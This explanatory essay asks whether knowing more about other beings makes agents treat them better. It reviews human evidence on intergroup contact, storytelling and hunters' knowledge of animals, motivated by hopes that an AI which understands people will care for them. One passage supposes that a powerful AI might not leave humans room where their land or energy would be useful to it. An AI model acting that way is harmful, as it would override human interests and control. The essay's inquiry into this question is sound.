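# Does knowing more about other beings make agents treat them better?

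## What does the question mean, and what would count as evidence?

A common hope about advanced artificial intelligence is that understanding people deeply will lead a system to care about them. Elon Musk said that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever suggested to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that people feel for animals because they model others with the circuit they use to model themselves. The general claim behind this hope is that knowing more about another being makes an agent treat that being better. Many people believe this of humans too, which is why schools organise exchange trips and animal charities make films about the inner lives of pigs.

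Nobody can yet observe how a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, treats people, so anyone checking the claim has to study agents that already exist. Humans are the obvious choice because they understand many other creatures and hold power over them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), drew the parallel with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) observes that very few authors have examined how a superintelligence would regard humans morally. Psychologists, however, have spent decades studying how people regard other groups and other animals. The evidence from humans could support the claim or count against it. "Humans are far from reliably human-friendly", in the words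 of a University of Cambridge essay on AI. Whether findings about humans also hold for machines is a separate question.

### Four things called knowing

Many languages have one verb for knowing facts and another for knowing people and places, but English uses "know" for both. In *Epistemology Personalized*, the philosopher Matthew Benton lists Spanish *saber* and *conocer*, German *wissen* and *kennen*, and French *savoir* and *connaître*. English speakers notice the difference when they try to use a single "knows" in both senses, as in "Hannah knows that penguins waddle, and Ted, John".

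Factual knowledge means true beliefs about what a being is like, how it works and what it will do, such as the belief that an octopus has three hearts. Acquaintance is the familiarity that comes from living or dealing with particular individuals. A woman who has walked the same dog for nine years knows which gate he will refuse to pass. Someone can know many facts about a person without being acquainted with them. Benton imagines Juan and Julia, who sit on the same large committee for years and learn each other's names, roles and opinions without ever speaking. People can also be acquainted without knowing an important fact about each other. In Benton's *The Epistemology of Interpersonal Relations*, a shopkeeper gets to know a girl who comes in for sweets, and neither learns that he is her father. Benton counts only two-way dealings as knowing a person. A looser sense is more useful for animals,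 because a milker can be thoroughly familiar with a cow that takes no interest in the milker.

Mind-reading, which psychologists also call theory of mind or cognitive empathy, is working out what another being thinks, wants or feels. A card player does it when he guesses from a pause that an opponent is bluffing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Edward Titchener brought the word "empathy" into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into", and it has since come to mean several different things. *The Nature of Empathy* separates its cognitive from its affective side, and a person's own distress at another's pain from concern for the other. Shared feeling (affective empathy) is feeling something of what another feels, and empathic concern is feeling for another, with a wish that things go well for them. A swindler who senses a widow's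 loneliness and exploits it reads her mind well but may have neither shared feeling nor empathic concern. If a researcher uses "empathy" for all of these, a link between empathy and kindness may show little more than that people who care about others treat them kindly.

The belief that a being can suffer is different again, because someone can hold it while knowing little else about the being. A child may have heard only that lobsters feel pain, and a physiologist who has mapped a lobster's nerves may still be undecided about whether it does. Psychologists treat this belief as part of mind attribution, the degree to which people credit a being with the capacity to think and feel. The belief is not always knowledge, since people can credit a being with too much or too little of that capacity.

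The question can be investigated only if knowing someone is defined separately from treating them well. Benton notes that some philosophers would include respect or empathy in what it means to know a person. That would make it true by definition that people treat those they know with some decency. Benton separates knowing a person from respecting or empathizing with them, and accepts that people in most cruel or abusive relationships still know one another.

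### Four things called treating better

"Treating better" is just as loose. A warmer attitude means liking a being more or disliking it less, and someone can feel warmly toward piglets and still eat pork. Moral concern means counting a being's interests as reasons in themselves for or against an action. The survey in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) gave respondents a similar idea, that such a being "matters for its own sake" and not only because somebody else has a use for it or is fond of it. A driver shows moral concern for a hedgehog if she brakes to keep it from dying rather than to protect her bumper.

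Kinder action is something the agent does, such as putting out water for birds in a heatwave. It does not require concern, since a dairy farmer may keep the cows comfortable only because comfortable cows give more milk. Restraint when kindness means giving something up is rarer, as when a farmer mows around a lark's nest and loses the hay. Strictly speaking, only kinder action and restraint are treatment, meaning what an agent does to a being rather than what it says or feels about it.

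*Poachers turned gamekeepers protect Kenya's elephants* (Wesangula, 2013), a news report from northern Kenya, shows why it matters whether kindness requires a sacrifice. Nicodemus Sampeere, aged 20, goes out unpaid to look for poachers and is happy to have helped save a few elephants. His elders taught him from childhood never to harm wild animals. But he has finished high school and cannot find work, and he asks, "what options for survival do I have?" His attitude is warm and his conduct is kind, but we don't know whether either would survive hunger. With AI, people most need to know whether a system will show restraint when that requires a sacrifice. They want a powerful system to leave them room even where their land or energy supply would be useful to it, and a friendly manner doesn't guarantee that. Unfortunately, this kind of restraint is also the hardest of the four to study. A questionnaire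 can easily measure attitudes and stated concern, but studying restraint means arranging or waiting for a situation in which kindness requires a sacrifice.

### A case where they come apart

The Scottish ivory hunter W. D. M. Bell shot about a thousand elephants. *The Wanderings of an Elephant Hunter* (Bell, 1923) describes how an old bull spends the day in dense bush, often within half a mile of the plantation he raided during the night, and can slip away from a pursuer silently. When the bull does charge, the noise is terrific, but an experienced hunter dismisses much of it as bluff, because the animal will often stop dead after a short rush and listen, expecting his enemy to be in full retreat. Bell also advises readers to dissect an elephant's head to learn where the brain lies. He calls elephants "splendid animals" and hopes his instructions will save some of them from "a lingering death".

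So Bell knew many facts about elephants, could predict their behavior well, clearly believed they could suffer, and admired them. His knowledge even made his conduct kinder in one respect, since an elephant shot in the brain dies at once, but it did not lead him to leave elephants alone. It also helped his business. Bell explains that an elephant shot through the heart usually runs, and its companions run with it and keep going for miles, while one that drops from a brain shot leaves the others at most mildly curious. One hunter cannot settle anything about people in general, and perhaps Bell would have been crueller had he known less. But his case shows that an agent can have three of the four kinds of knowing, and some tenderness, and still go on killing.

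People may also show moral regard for an AI while believing it has little or no capacity to feel, according to *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025). The paper mentions that some people are troubled by videos of someone hitting Boston Dynamics robots. Many participants who were reluctant to harm an AI called doing so "just wrong" or a sign of bad character.

### Three ways to read a link

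Suppose that people who know more about a being do tend to treat it better. The same work notes a roughly similar link, that the more people think an animal or a human group can feel, the more they tend to value it. There are three rival explanations.

Knowledge may produce concern, and the hope that AI will treat other beings better as it learns more about them depends on this. Some people reject the idea on principle. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This agrees with David Hume's view, as Oxford University Press (2015) summarises it, that learning about the world should not change what one desires.

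Or people who already care about other beings may seek to learn about them, as when a girl who loves horses reads every book on horses in the library. People can also change their beliefs to fit their conduct. For example, someone who wants to keep eating pork may come to believe that pigs feel little.

Or a third factor, such as a job or a threat, may shape both knowledge and treatment. Kuyaso Lokoloi, who patrols with Sampeere, killed his first elephant at 15 and poached for about ten years. He says he could bring down a bull with one bullet. The changes Wesangula reports are mostly in Lokoloi's circumstances: rangers had begun to shoot suspected poachers, middlemen kept nearly all the ivory money, and the patrols offered some prospect of a job and a share in tourism. Lokoloi also speaks of giving back to a world he has taken from, so remorse may well have played a part, but he does not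 mention learning anything new about elephants. A visitor who met only the patrol would find men who knew elephants well and protected them, and could easily conclude that the knowledge had led to the protection.

A third factor, such as a person's job, can also link knowledge to worse treatment. *What Enables Size-Selective Trophy Hunting of Wildlife?* points out that hunting guides in British Columbia and Alberta work in fixed territories and have a strong financial incentive to learn about them. The same job leads to both the knowledge and the killing. People who live by hunting and fishing learn so much about animals that *Warfare-induced mammal population declines in Southwestern Africa* used interviews with expert hunters to reconstruct what had happened to the wildlife. Across a whole population, then, knowledge might go with worse treatment even if, among people in the same job, learning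 more made each person a little gentler. The three explanations can also all be true at once, since fondness leads to reading and reading may deepen fondness.

### Why a survey is not enough

In a hypothetical village, all 200 residents have bats in the attic. A researcher gives everyone a quiz about bats and checks who has left the bats alone. Of the 100 residents with the higher scores, 70 have done so, compared with 40 of the 100 with the lower scores.

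Three different histories could produce exactly these figures. Learning about bats may have persuaded people to spare them, raising the number who do from 40 in 100 to 70. Or 110 villagers may have liked bats from the start, and 70 of them read about bats, as did 30 of the other 90, but the reading changed nobody. Or a nature reserve may employ 60 of the villagers, teach all of them about bats and dismiss anyone who disturbs a roost. Of those 60, 54 obey. Among the other 140, 40 in every 100 spare their bats, whether or not they know about them.

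Asking about people's jobs would reveal the reserve as a factor, which is an improvement. But a researcher can allow only for factors she has thought of and measured, and even if she knew everyone's job, she still couldn't tell from that whether the liking or the reading came first.

So she goes to a second village of 200, where hardly anyone knows about bats yet and there is no reserve. She draws lots to pick one hundred people to hear a talk about bats, and the other hundred hear a talk of the same length about roof tiles. This is called random assignment. Because chance alone decides who hears which talk, the two groups have roughly equal numbers of bat-lovers and nervous people, and are roughly alike in ways nobody thought to measure. If the groups later behave differently, the talk is the likely reason.

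| What is really going on | Survey: how many spare the bats, per 100 high scorers and per 100 low scorers | Experiment: how many spare the bats, per 100 who heard the bat talk and per 100 who heard the tile talk |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge produces concern | 70 and 40 | 70 and 40 |
| Those who care seek knowledge | 70 and 40 | 55 and 55 |
| A job shapes both | 70 and 40 | 40 and 40 |

Real results would vary around these figures. With groups of this size, chance could easily produce a gap of five or ten people, but it would be very unlikely to produce a gap of thirty.

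Random assignment also has limits. Besides facts, the talk may include a likeable speaker, appealing photographs and a broad hint about what listeners ought to do, so isolating the effect of the facts requires a comparison talk with everything except the facts. The researcher also needs to check behaviour again later, because a villager who spares the bats that evening may not do so next spring. And researchers can't randomly assign people to spend twenty years working in a slaughterhouse, so the evidence about long acquaintance comes largely from observing people who chose their circumstances or ended up in them by chance.

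### Reading the numbers

The correlation, r, measures how closely two quantities go together on a scale from -1 to 1. At 0 they have no straight-line relation, and at 1 or -1 either can be calculated exactly from the other. In the village survey, r is about 0.30. An r of 0.10 is much weaker. If half of a population knows a lot and half of the population spares the bats, an r of 0.10 means that 55 in 100 of those who know a lot spare them, compared with 45 in 100 of the rest. A negative r means that one quantity tends to fall as the other rises, so it is often the welcome result in research on prejudice. Because r is the same whichever quantity comes first, it cannot show which of the two is the cause.

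Experimenters more often report differences in standard deviations (SDs). The SD measures how spread out scores are in a population; on many measures, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. Suppose people rate their warmth towards bats from 0 to 100, with an average of 50 and an SD of 20. A talk that raises the average to 54 has moved it by 0.2 SD. The typical listener would then rate bats more warmly than about 58 per cent of people who did not hear the talk, compared with 50 per cent if the talk had no effect. A shift of 0.5 SD would raise that figure to about 69 per cent. With two groups of equal size, 0.2 SD corresponds to an r of about 0.10.

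A mediator is a variable through which a cause is thought to produce its effect. For example, the bat talk might work by making people less afraid. To test this, the researcher measures fear after the talk and checks whether the talk lowered it, and whether, among people who heard the same talk, those who were less afraid were kinder to bats. If the gap in kindness between the two groups shrinks once she adjusts for fear, she concludes that the talk worked partly by reducing fear. But because she assigned only the talk at random, and not the fear, the link between less fear and more kindness is still a correlation. All three rival explanations therefore apply to that link, even in an otherwise good experiment.

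A meta-analysis combines many studies of the same question. The analyst converts each result into a common unit, such as r or SDs, and takes an average that gives more weight to larger and more precise studies. For example, if three experiments find effects of 0.1 SD with 1,000 people, 0.4 SD with 100 and 0.5 SD with 50, the plain average is 0.33 SD, but weighting by the number of people lowers it to about 0.14 SD. Analysts can also check whether effects differ between kinds of study, such as surveys and experiments. They cannot correct flaws in the original studies. If researchers don't publish disappointing results, the average will be too high. Averaging five hundred surveys gives a very precise estimate of how strongly knowledge and caring are related, but it doesn't show whether the knowledge led to the caring.

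## Does contact with another group reduce prejudice?

Psychologists have studied intergroup contact for some seventy years. The term means face-to-face dealings between members of different social groups, such as sharing a room with someone of another race or working beside someone of another religion. Contact acquaints people with particular members of a group and usually teaches them some facts about the group as well. It can also bring friendship, shared aims and less fear, so if it makes people kinder, that alone doesn't prove that knowledge caused the change. But if contact has little effect, that counts against the idea that knowing others leads people to treat them well, because most people never get to know an unfamiliar group better than by spending time with its members.

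### Allport's hypothesis

The American psychologist Gordon Allport set out the contact hypothesis, that contact between groups reduces prejudice, in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). He was generalizing from earlier studies, which had suggested that white Americans became less prejudiced against black Americans when housing and workplaces stopped separating them. As Paluck, Green and Green (2019) point out in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, Allport did not think all contact would have this effect. He warned that where people met only casually, the result could be "the more contact the more trouble". He expected contact to work best under four conditions: the two groups have equal status in the situation, they share a goal, they cooperate to reach it, and authorities, law or custom support their meeting. A master and a servant who see each other every day fail the first condition.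 A football team with players from both groups may come close to meeting all four.

### Five hundred studies, few of them experiments

For many psychologists, Pettigrew and Tropp (2006), in *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory*, settled whether contact reduces prejudice. They combined 515 studies from the 1940s to 2000, with more than 250,000 participants in 38 countries, and found that people with more contact were typically less prejudiced. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, gives their average effect as 0.43 SD, or an r of about -0.21. In a population where half the people had contact and half were prejudiced, this would mean that about 40% of those with contact were prejudiced, compared with 60% of those without. Pettigrew and Tropp also concluded that Allport's conditions helped but were not essential, that the reduction in prejudice usually extended beyond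 the people met to their whole group, and that more rigorous studies found larger effects. They saw "little need to demonstrate further contact's general ability to lessen prejudice".

However, only 5 per cent of the 515 studies were experiments. Another 24 per cent compared people who had taken part in a programme with people who had not, without assigning them at random, and 71 per cent were surveys. In one widely cited survey, Pettigrew questioned 3,806 people in France, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. Those who reported contact with immigrants thought better of them, even after he allowed for seven other factors. But people who dislike immigrants can avoid them, so the attitude may have come first. Pettigrew and Tropp tested for this and thought it did not explain their finding. The experiments were often brief. In one, a gay man answered a college class's questions for 90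 minutes, and the researchers measured the students' attitudes within the hour. Only eight of the experiments measured anything a day or more later.

### What better experiments found

Paluck and colleagues therefore gathered every experiment they could find that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day after it began, 27 in all. The average effect was 0.39 SD, almost the same as in 2006, and 24 of the 27 comparisons they could calculate favoured contact. An effect of that size would leave the typical participant less prejudiced than about 65 per cent of people who had no contact.

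But the larger experiments tended to find smaller effects, which often means that researchers have left small, disappointing experiments unpublished. Paluck and colleagues projected the trend to an infinitely large experiment and estimated an effect of about zero, though with a very wide margin of error. Three of the experiments had a pre-analysis plan, a document in which researchers commit in advance to what they will measure and how. The average effect in those three was 0.016 SD, compared with 0.45 SD in the others. Three experiments are very few, and they tested very different kinds of contact: doorstep conversations in Miami, shared rooms in the Norwegian army and computer classes in Nigeria. Still, the result suggested that much of the 0.39 SD came from selective reporting.

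Lowe had many more such experiments. He searched three public registries where researchers post their plans, found 53 suitable experiments among 2,483 entries, and obtained results for 41, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries. He counted only the main outcomes that the researchers had named beforehand, so they could not choose measures after seeing the results. In experiments where contact was the only difference between the groups, the average effect was 0.08 SD, enough to raise the share of people giving a tolerant answer from 50% to 54%. Where contact was combined with something else, such as job training, the effect was 0.13 SD. Effects were no longer smaller in larger experiments, which suggests that his method had removed most of the selective reporting. Seven experiments with online contact, most of them text chats between supporters of rival political parties, had effects about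 0.25 SD larger than the rest. People may be less anxious when they type, or they may guess more easily what the researchers hope to find. None of the 41 experiments concerned race relations in the United States, the problem that gave rise to the contact hypothesis.

The most recent review is more favourable. Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, covered 61 papers on face-to-face contact, registered or not, with 209 outcomes and more than 30,000 participants. The average effect was 0.29 SD, and 0.15 SD in registered experiments alone. Suspiciously many results were only just statistically significant, a sign that some researchers had tried several analyses and reported one that gave a significant result. Two corrections for selective reporting lowered the average to 0.24 and 0.17 SD, both still clearly above zero. Only 8 of the 209 outcomes were significantly negative.

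The two reviews' estimates differ partly because Lowe and Clochard chose different outcomes. When Lowe applied his rules for choosing outcomes to 13 experiments that an earlier version of Clochard's review had also covered, he got 0.04 SD, while Clochard had got 0.12. Lowe's rules seem safer because they leave researchers less room to choose a result after seeing it. Contact therefore seems to reduce prejudice, but usually not by much. A reasonable estimate for a well-run programme is around 0.1 SD, about a quarter of the 2006 figure.

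### Following the same people for years

Half of the experiments in Lowe's review involved an hour of contact or less, but a friendship may take years to change someone. Researchers study contact in ordinary life by surveying the same people repeatedly. *A comparative multi-method re-analysis of the longitudinal evidence* (Friehs, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) applied three statistical models to each of 31 such datasets, with 33,348 participants in total.

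An invented example shows how the models differ. Once a year for three years, Vera and Karl report how many immigrants they talk to in a typical week and how warmly they feel towards immigrants, from 0 to 100. Vera reports talking to 5, 7 and 6 immigrants, with warmth of 71, 69 and 70. Karl reports talking to 1, 3 and 2, with warmth of 41, 39 and 40.

Most earlier evidence of this kind came from the cross-lagged panel model, which researchers use to check whether contact in one year predicts attitudes in the next, after accounting for the attitudes people already had. But Vera's answer in a single year is only a rough guide to how warm she generally is. Her many conversations are further evidence of her lasting openness, so they help predict her warmth the next year even if they don't cause it. Similarly, a lasting preference for authority and conformity could keep both Karl's contact and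 his warmth low.

The full-forward model reduces this problem by also adjusting for the answers from all earlier years, which show more fully what each person was like to begin with. The random-intercept model separates each person's long-run average from the yearly changes around it. Researchers can then check whether a year in which Vera has more contact than her average is followed by one in which she is warmer than her average. In the example it isn't, because both she and Karl had the most contact in the second year but were exactly as warm as their own averages in the third. Yet Vera has more contact than Karl every year and is 30 points warmer.

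The real data looked much like this. With the cross-lagged panel model, Friehs and colleagues found a small effect of contact on later attitudes, about 0.05 on the scale of r. The effect was 0.02 with the full-forward model and 0.01 with the random-intercept model, neither distinguishable from zero. People's long-run averages for contact and attitudes had a correlation of about 0.3. So people who generally have more contact tend to be warmer toward the other group, but there was no clear sign that people become warmer after having more contact than usual. We would expect this pattern if open-minded people seek contact, or if something else, such as upbringing, shapes both contact and attitudes.

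Friehs and colleagues do not think they have refuted the contact hypothesis. Most people in these surveys had settled habits, and a first meeting with a refugee probably changes someone more than the hundredth. They expect larger effects when a person's social life changes suddenly, for example on starting university. Only about a quarter of the datasets were large enough to detect the small effects typical in this field, although pooling all 31 makes up for much of that. The random-intercept model also can't show how people's averages arose. If a friendship at age eight had made Vera permanently warmer, that warmth would be part of her average. The re-analysis is therefore good evidence that everyday changes in contact matter little, but weaker evidence about the lasting effects of early contact.

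### Mixed football teams in Iraq

In June 2014 the armed group ISIS captured Mosul, and its offensive drove about 100,000 Christians into Iraqi Kurdistan overnight. Many of them believe that their Muslim neighbours were complicit. *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) describes an experiment in a two-month amateur football league. Mousa recruited 42 Christian teams in two northern cities and told them that each would receive three extra players, who might not be Christian. She ranked the teams by how much their players felt they had in common with Sunni Arabs, paired teams with similar scores, and randomly chose which team in each pair would receive Muslims and which Christians. The Muslim players had also fled ISIS. Teammates had to cooperate to win, they played on an equal footing, and local Christian leaders backed the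 league, so Allport's conditions largely held.

Afterwards, Christians with Muslim teammates were 26 percentage points more likely to vote to give a sportsmanship prize to a Muslim from another team, and 13 points more likely to say they would join a mixed team next season. Six months later, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims every week. Some were training with new teammates, since 15 per cent of the mixed teams had recruited Muslims from other teams or from the neighbourhood.

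Mousa found no detectable difference in behaviour off the pitch between Christians from mixed teams and the other Christian players. Both groups were about as likely to come to a mixed dinner with traditional dancing, to which every player was invited, and to use the $8 voucher each player received for a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul. When she let them donate a dollar, they were also about as likely to choose a charity that helps people of both faiths over a Christian organisation, usually their church. Christians from mixed teams were no more comfortable with having Muslim neighbours and blamed Muslim civilians just as much for what Christians had suffered, but they agreed more strongly that dividing Iraq into ethnic and religious groups is arbitrary.

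The simplest interpretation is that the players came to like the Muslims they knew and felt much as before about the rest. But some tests were also more demanding than others. Voting for a prize takes little effort, whereas dinner in Mosul meant a 40-minute drive to a city that Christians had fled. Perhaps the players had become a little friendlier towards all Muslims, but not enough to make that journey. That can't be the whole explanation, because the donation was only a dollar and weekly training takes far more effort. Players on mixed teams that reached the final did become more tolerant of Muslim strangers, so an unusually happy experience may also change attitudes towards people outside the team, though Mousa had not planned that comparison.

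### Mixed computer classes in Nigeria

Scacco and Warren (2018), in *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?*, ran an experiment in Kaduna, a northern Nigerian city where riots since 2000 had led Christians and Muslims to live in separate districts. They took a random sample of 849 young men from poor neighbourhoods and drew lots to decide who got a place on a sixteen-week computer course, whether each student's class was mixed or all of one religion, and whether his learning partner shared his religion. The course had no lessons about peace, so the men had little reason to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

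The month after the course ended, men from mixed classes agreed with hostile stereotypes as much as men from single-religion classes did. But they discriminated significantly less against the other religion when the men then played two games with real money. In the dictator game, a player divides a sum between himself and someone else, and in the destruction game, he can reduce what someone else has.

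Scacco and Warren compared men from mixed and single-religion classes with men who had not taken the course. Men from mixed classes discriminated only slightly less than men who had not taken it, while men from single-religion classes discriminated significantly more. It seems that sixteen weeks with only members of their own religion made the men in single-religion classes less fair, and that mixing mainly prevented this. Without the third group, Scacco and Warren would probably have concluded that mixing made the men fairer. Other researchers often compare only mixed and unmixed groups, so some of the benefit they credit to contact may also come from the unmixed groups becoming less fair.

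### People met and people never met

Nobody can meet more than a few members of a large group, so it matters whether goodwill spreads to the rest. Lowe's review suggests that it spreads poorly. In twelve comparisons within experiments, the effect of contact on outcomes for the wider group was 0.14 to 0.2 SD smaller than on outcomes that included the people met. Clochard found a smaller gap, and the effect on the whole group was still clearly positive. This fits better with Pettigrew and Tropp's 2006 conclusion, although Clochard's average again includes unregistered experiments. Lowe's comparison is the fairer test because the participants and the contact are the same for both outcomes, but a dozen comparisons can't settle the question.

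### Bad encounters

Contact can also go badly. *Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact* (Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) combined 238 samples with a total of 152,985 participants. Negative contact was linked to higher prejudice significantly more strongly than positive contact was linked to lower prejudice. The difference was especially large where people wanted to avoid the other group and were free to do so.

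The reason they suggest is that someone who enjoys a first conversation with a foreign neighbour will probably have more and gradually form a varied and moderate picture. Someone who finds it unpleasant will avoid the neighbour and never find out that he was having a bad day. People report good encounters more often than bad ones, so many mildly pleasant meetings may offset a few bad ones.

Much of this evidence is correlational, and prejudiced people may provoke hostile encounters or remember ordinary ones as hostile. When Friehs and colleagues looked at negative contact over time, its effect was about the same size as that of positive contact, and neither effect was distinguishable from zero in the two stricter models. It is therefore uncertain whether negative contact increases prejudice more than positive contact reduces it.

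Even friendly, well-organised contact sometimes has unwelcome results. Lowe describes an experiment in which young Lebanese and Syrian people attended either mixed or separate classes for twelve weeks. Two weeks after the classes ended, those from mixed classes expressed less prejudice but were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. The researchers suspect that the participants in mixed classes wanted a break from each other.

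### The defenders' reply

Pettigrew wrote in 2021 that contact theory is "one of the best-supported theories in social psychology". Its defenders can point out that Allport never expected mere contact to do much, so a low average effect across varied programmes may only show that many were badly designed. In 2019 this was hard to check, because none of the experiments that Paluck and colleagues reviewed had deliberately varied Allport's conditions. Several researchers have since varied them, and Lowe reviews their results.

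His own experiment tested common goals by randomly assigning Indian cricketers to opponents and to teams of one caste or several. Playing alongside men of other castes clearly improved how players behaved towards them. Players whose teammates all came from other castes later picked about 50 per cent more men of other castes for a future match. Playing against men of other castes had, if anything, a bad effect. In a factory in West Bengal, the economist Arkadev Ghosh assigned Hindu workers to all-Hindu teams or to teams that included Muslims. The mixed teams produced less on tasks that required constant coordination, but these were the only tasks on which mixing tended to improve the Hindus' attitudes. In Mexico, Greene and colleagues had supporters of rival parties work together in pairs for ten minutes. Some pairs knew that both partners' answers would count equally towards the reward, and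 others knew that only one partner's would. Both groups became more tolerant immediately, but the change lasted only among those who had worked as equals.

So Allport was probably right that the conditions help, but meeting all of them does not guarantee a large effect. Norwegian recruits who shared rooms for eight weeks had equal rank, common tasks and officers who enforced cooperation. Those who roomed with members of ethnic minorities came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but were no more likely to think that immigrants make Norway a better place to live. In Hungary, researchers randomised school seating plans, and pupils spent several hundred hours beside classmates of another ethnic group. This had no detectable effect on friendships or discrimination. Across registered face-to-face experiments that were long and met all four conditions, Lowe found an average effect of only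 0.05 SD. He adds that even an effect this small could be worthwhile where contact is as cheap as a seating plan, which a school system could use for millions of children.

Clochard questions whether the programmes met the conditions as fully as their designers believed. In most of the 61 papers, the researchers claim to have met at least one condition. But outside raters who read descriptions of the experiments judged each condition to be about two thirds fulfilled on average, and found none completely met in any experiment. A defender could therefore argue that nobody has yet tried contact as Allport meant it. However, experiments that the raters scored higher for common goals had smaller effects, the opposite of what Allport would have predicted. This is only a correlation across very different programmes, none of which scored very low for common goals. The cricket experiment is better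 evidence about common goals because it compared men who shared a goal with men who were trying to beat each other.

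## Is knowledge the part of contact that works?

Contact can bring friendship and reduce fear as well as provide knowledge, but early theorists thought the knowledge mattered most. They believed that prejudice came largely from ignorance, which contact would replace with facts. Pettigrew and Tropp (2008), in *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?*, connect this idea with the Human Relations Movement in the mid-twentieth-century United States, which held "Brotherhood Dinners" every February so that members of different groups could discover how similar they were. The organisers avoided political conflict and unequal institutions. Allport also emphasised knowledge, and researchers followed him for decades.

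### Knowledge, anxiety and empathy

Pettigrew and Tropp compared knowledge with two other possible mediators: reduced anxiety about meeting the other group, and empathy, which included taking the other group's perspective. They estimated that more than 750 studies of contact existed by then, but found only 54 that measured contact, prejudice and at least one of the three mediators.

In the samples that measured knowledge, people whose contact was 1 SD above average knew 0.22 SD more than average about the other group. Among people with equal contact, those who knew 1 SD more were 0.078 SD less prejudiced. Through knowledge, then, 1 SD more contact could reduce prejudice by about 0.017 SD (0.22 × 0.078). The total link between contact and prejudice in these samples was -0.30, so knowledge could account for about 6% of it.

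The 0.078 comes from a raw correlation of -0.14 between knowledge and prejudice. Part of that correlation exists only because people with more contact both know more and are less prejudiced. This part is contact's correlation with knowledge (0.22) times its correlation with prejudice (-0.30), or -0.066. Subtracting it leaves -0.074. Knowledge also varies a little less among people with equal contact, and dividing by 1 - 0.22² to allow for this gives -0.078.

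The same calculation gives much larger shares for anxiety and empathy. The last column shows the calculation repeated without the most extreme results, which Pettigrew and Tropp removed until the rest differed no more than chance would explain.

| Mediator | Samples (people) | Contact to mediator | Mediator to prejudice, at equal contact | Product | Whole link | Share | Share without extreme results |
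|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 17 (2,543) | 0.22 | -0.078 | -0.017 | -0.30 | 6% | 15% |
| Anxiety | 60 (13,343) | -0.29 | 0.312 | -0.090 | -0.29 | 31% | 24% |
| Empathy | 14 (2,362) | 0.35 | -0.320 | -0.112 | -0.37 | 30% | 40% |

People with more contact knew more. When extreme results were excluded, contact was more strongly linked to knowledge (0.33) than to reduced anxiety (0.23). But people who knew more were hardly any less prejudiced, and in at least one sample they were slightly more prejudiced. Knowledge was also almost unrelated to empathy, with a correlation of 0.05 in the few samples that measured both.

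These shares are only suggestive because they come from correlations. Someone who already likes immigrants may for that reason relax in their company and read about their countries. The better experiments also suggest that contact lowers prejudice by only about 0.1 SD, which corresponds to an r of about -0.05. If that is right, most of the -0.30 isn't an effect of contact, and the shares in the table mainly describe differences between people who were already tolerant and people who weren't.

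The comparison may also understate the role of knowledge. Questions about feeling nervous around immigrants resemble questions about prejudice much more than questions about immigrants' customs do, so anxiety would correlate more strongly with prejudice even if it had no more effect. The mediators also overlap, so their shares cannot simply be added up. In nine samples that measured both anxiety and empathy, the two together accounted for about half of the link between contact and prejudice. Pettigrew and Tropp had too few studies to separate working out what others feel from feeling something for them, so their result for empathy doesn't show how much the first contributes.

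Still, the small share for factual knowledge is evidence against a large effect. If tolerant people seek out facts, the correlation between knowledge and tolerance should overstate the effect of knowledge, and that correlation is already weak. A large effect could exist only if something weakened the correlation, such as poor measures of knowledge or hostile people who study their enemies.

### Facts and stories on the doorstep

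Researchers can test the effect of knowledge more directly by choosing at random who receives facts. Kalla and Broockman (2019) did this in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, door-to-door canvassers in Tennessee and California had one of three conversations with each of 2,374 voters. In the first, voters gave their opinion of unauthorized immigrants, then the canvasser corrected common misconceptions and argued for more welcoming policies. The second added an exchange of stories, and the canvasser didn't criticise anything the voter said. Canvassers talked about immigrants they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants, and asked voters to recall a time when someone had shown them compassion. The third was about a minute of talk about something unrelated, such as housing.

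The voters later answered surveys seemingly unrelated to the visit. The attitudes of those who had heard only facts and arguments differed by just 0.02 SD from those of voters who had talked about something unrelated, a difference chance could easily produce. Also exchanging stories improved attitudes by 0.08 SD, and some of the improvement remained four and a half months later. The share of pro-immigrant policies that voters strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. An effect of 0.08 SD is small, but it equals the average Lowe found for contact itself, and these conversations lasted about eleven minutes.

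The conversations also worked when the canvasser wasn't an immigrant, so brief contact with one doesn't explain the result. Length might matter, since the conversations without stories lasted only about five minutes, but a second experiment makes this less likely. In four other cities, canvassers talked to voters about transgender people and showed them a video of a transgender woman describing how a restaurant manager tried to make her use the men's toilet and other customers intervened. With some voters, the canvassers also exchanged personal stories. This made the conversations nearly three minutes longer, but attitudes improved by 0.08 SD with or without the exchange. In a third experiment, exchanging stories by telephone had an effect of 0.04 SD.

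Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, then tested the kinds of storytelling separately in three more field studies and a survey experiment. In the field studies, hearing about the experiences of someone from the other group was enough; the effect was no smaller when canvassers stopped asking voters to recall similar experiences of their own.

Whether this counts as an effect of knowledge depends on what a listener gets from a story. A voter who watches the video learns what happened to one woman and how she felt about it. If she is truthful, that is factual knowledge about her. It may be especially good knowledge of her mind, since Eyal, Steffel and Epley conclude in *Perspective Mistaking* that understanding someone's mind accurately requires hearing that person's perspective rather than imagining it. On this view, the facts in the other conversation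 failed because they described immigrants in general and left out what any one immigrant had been through.

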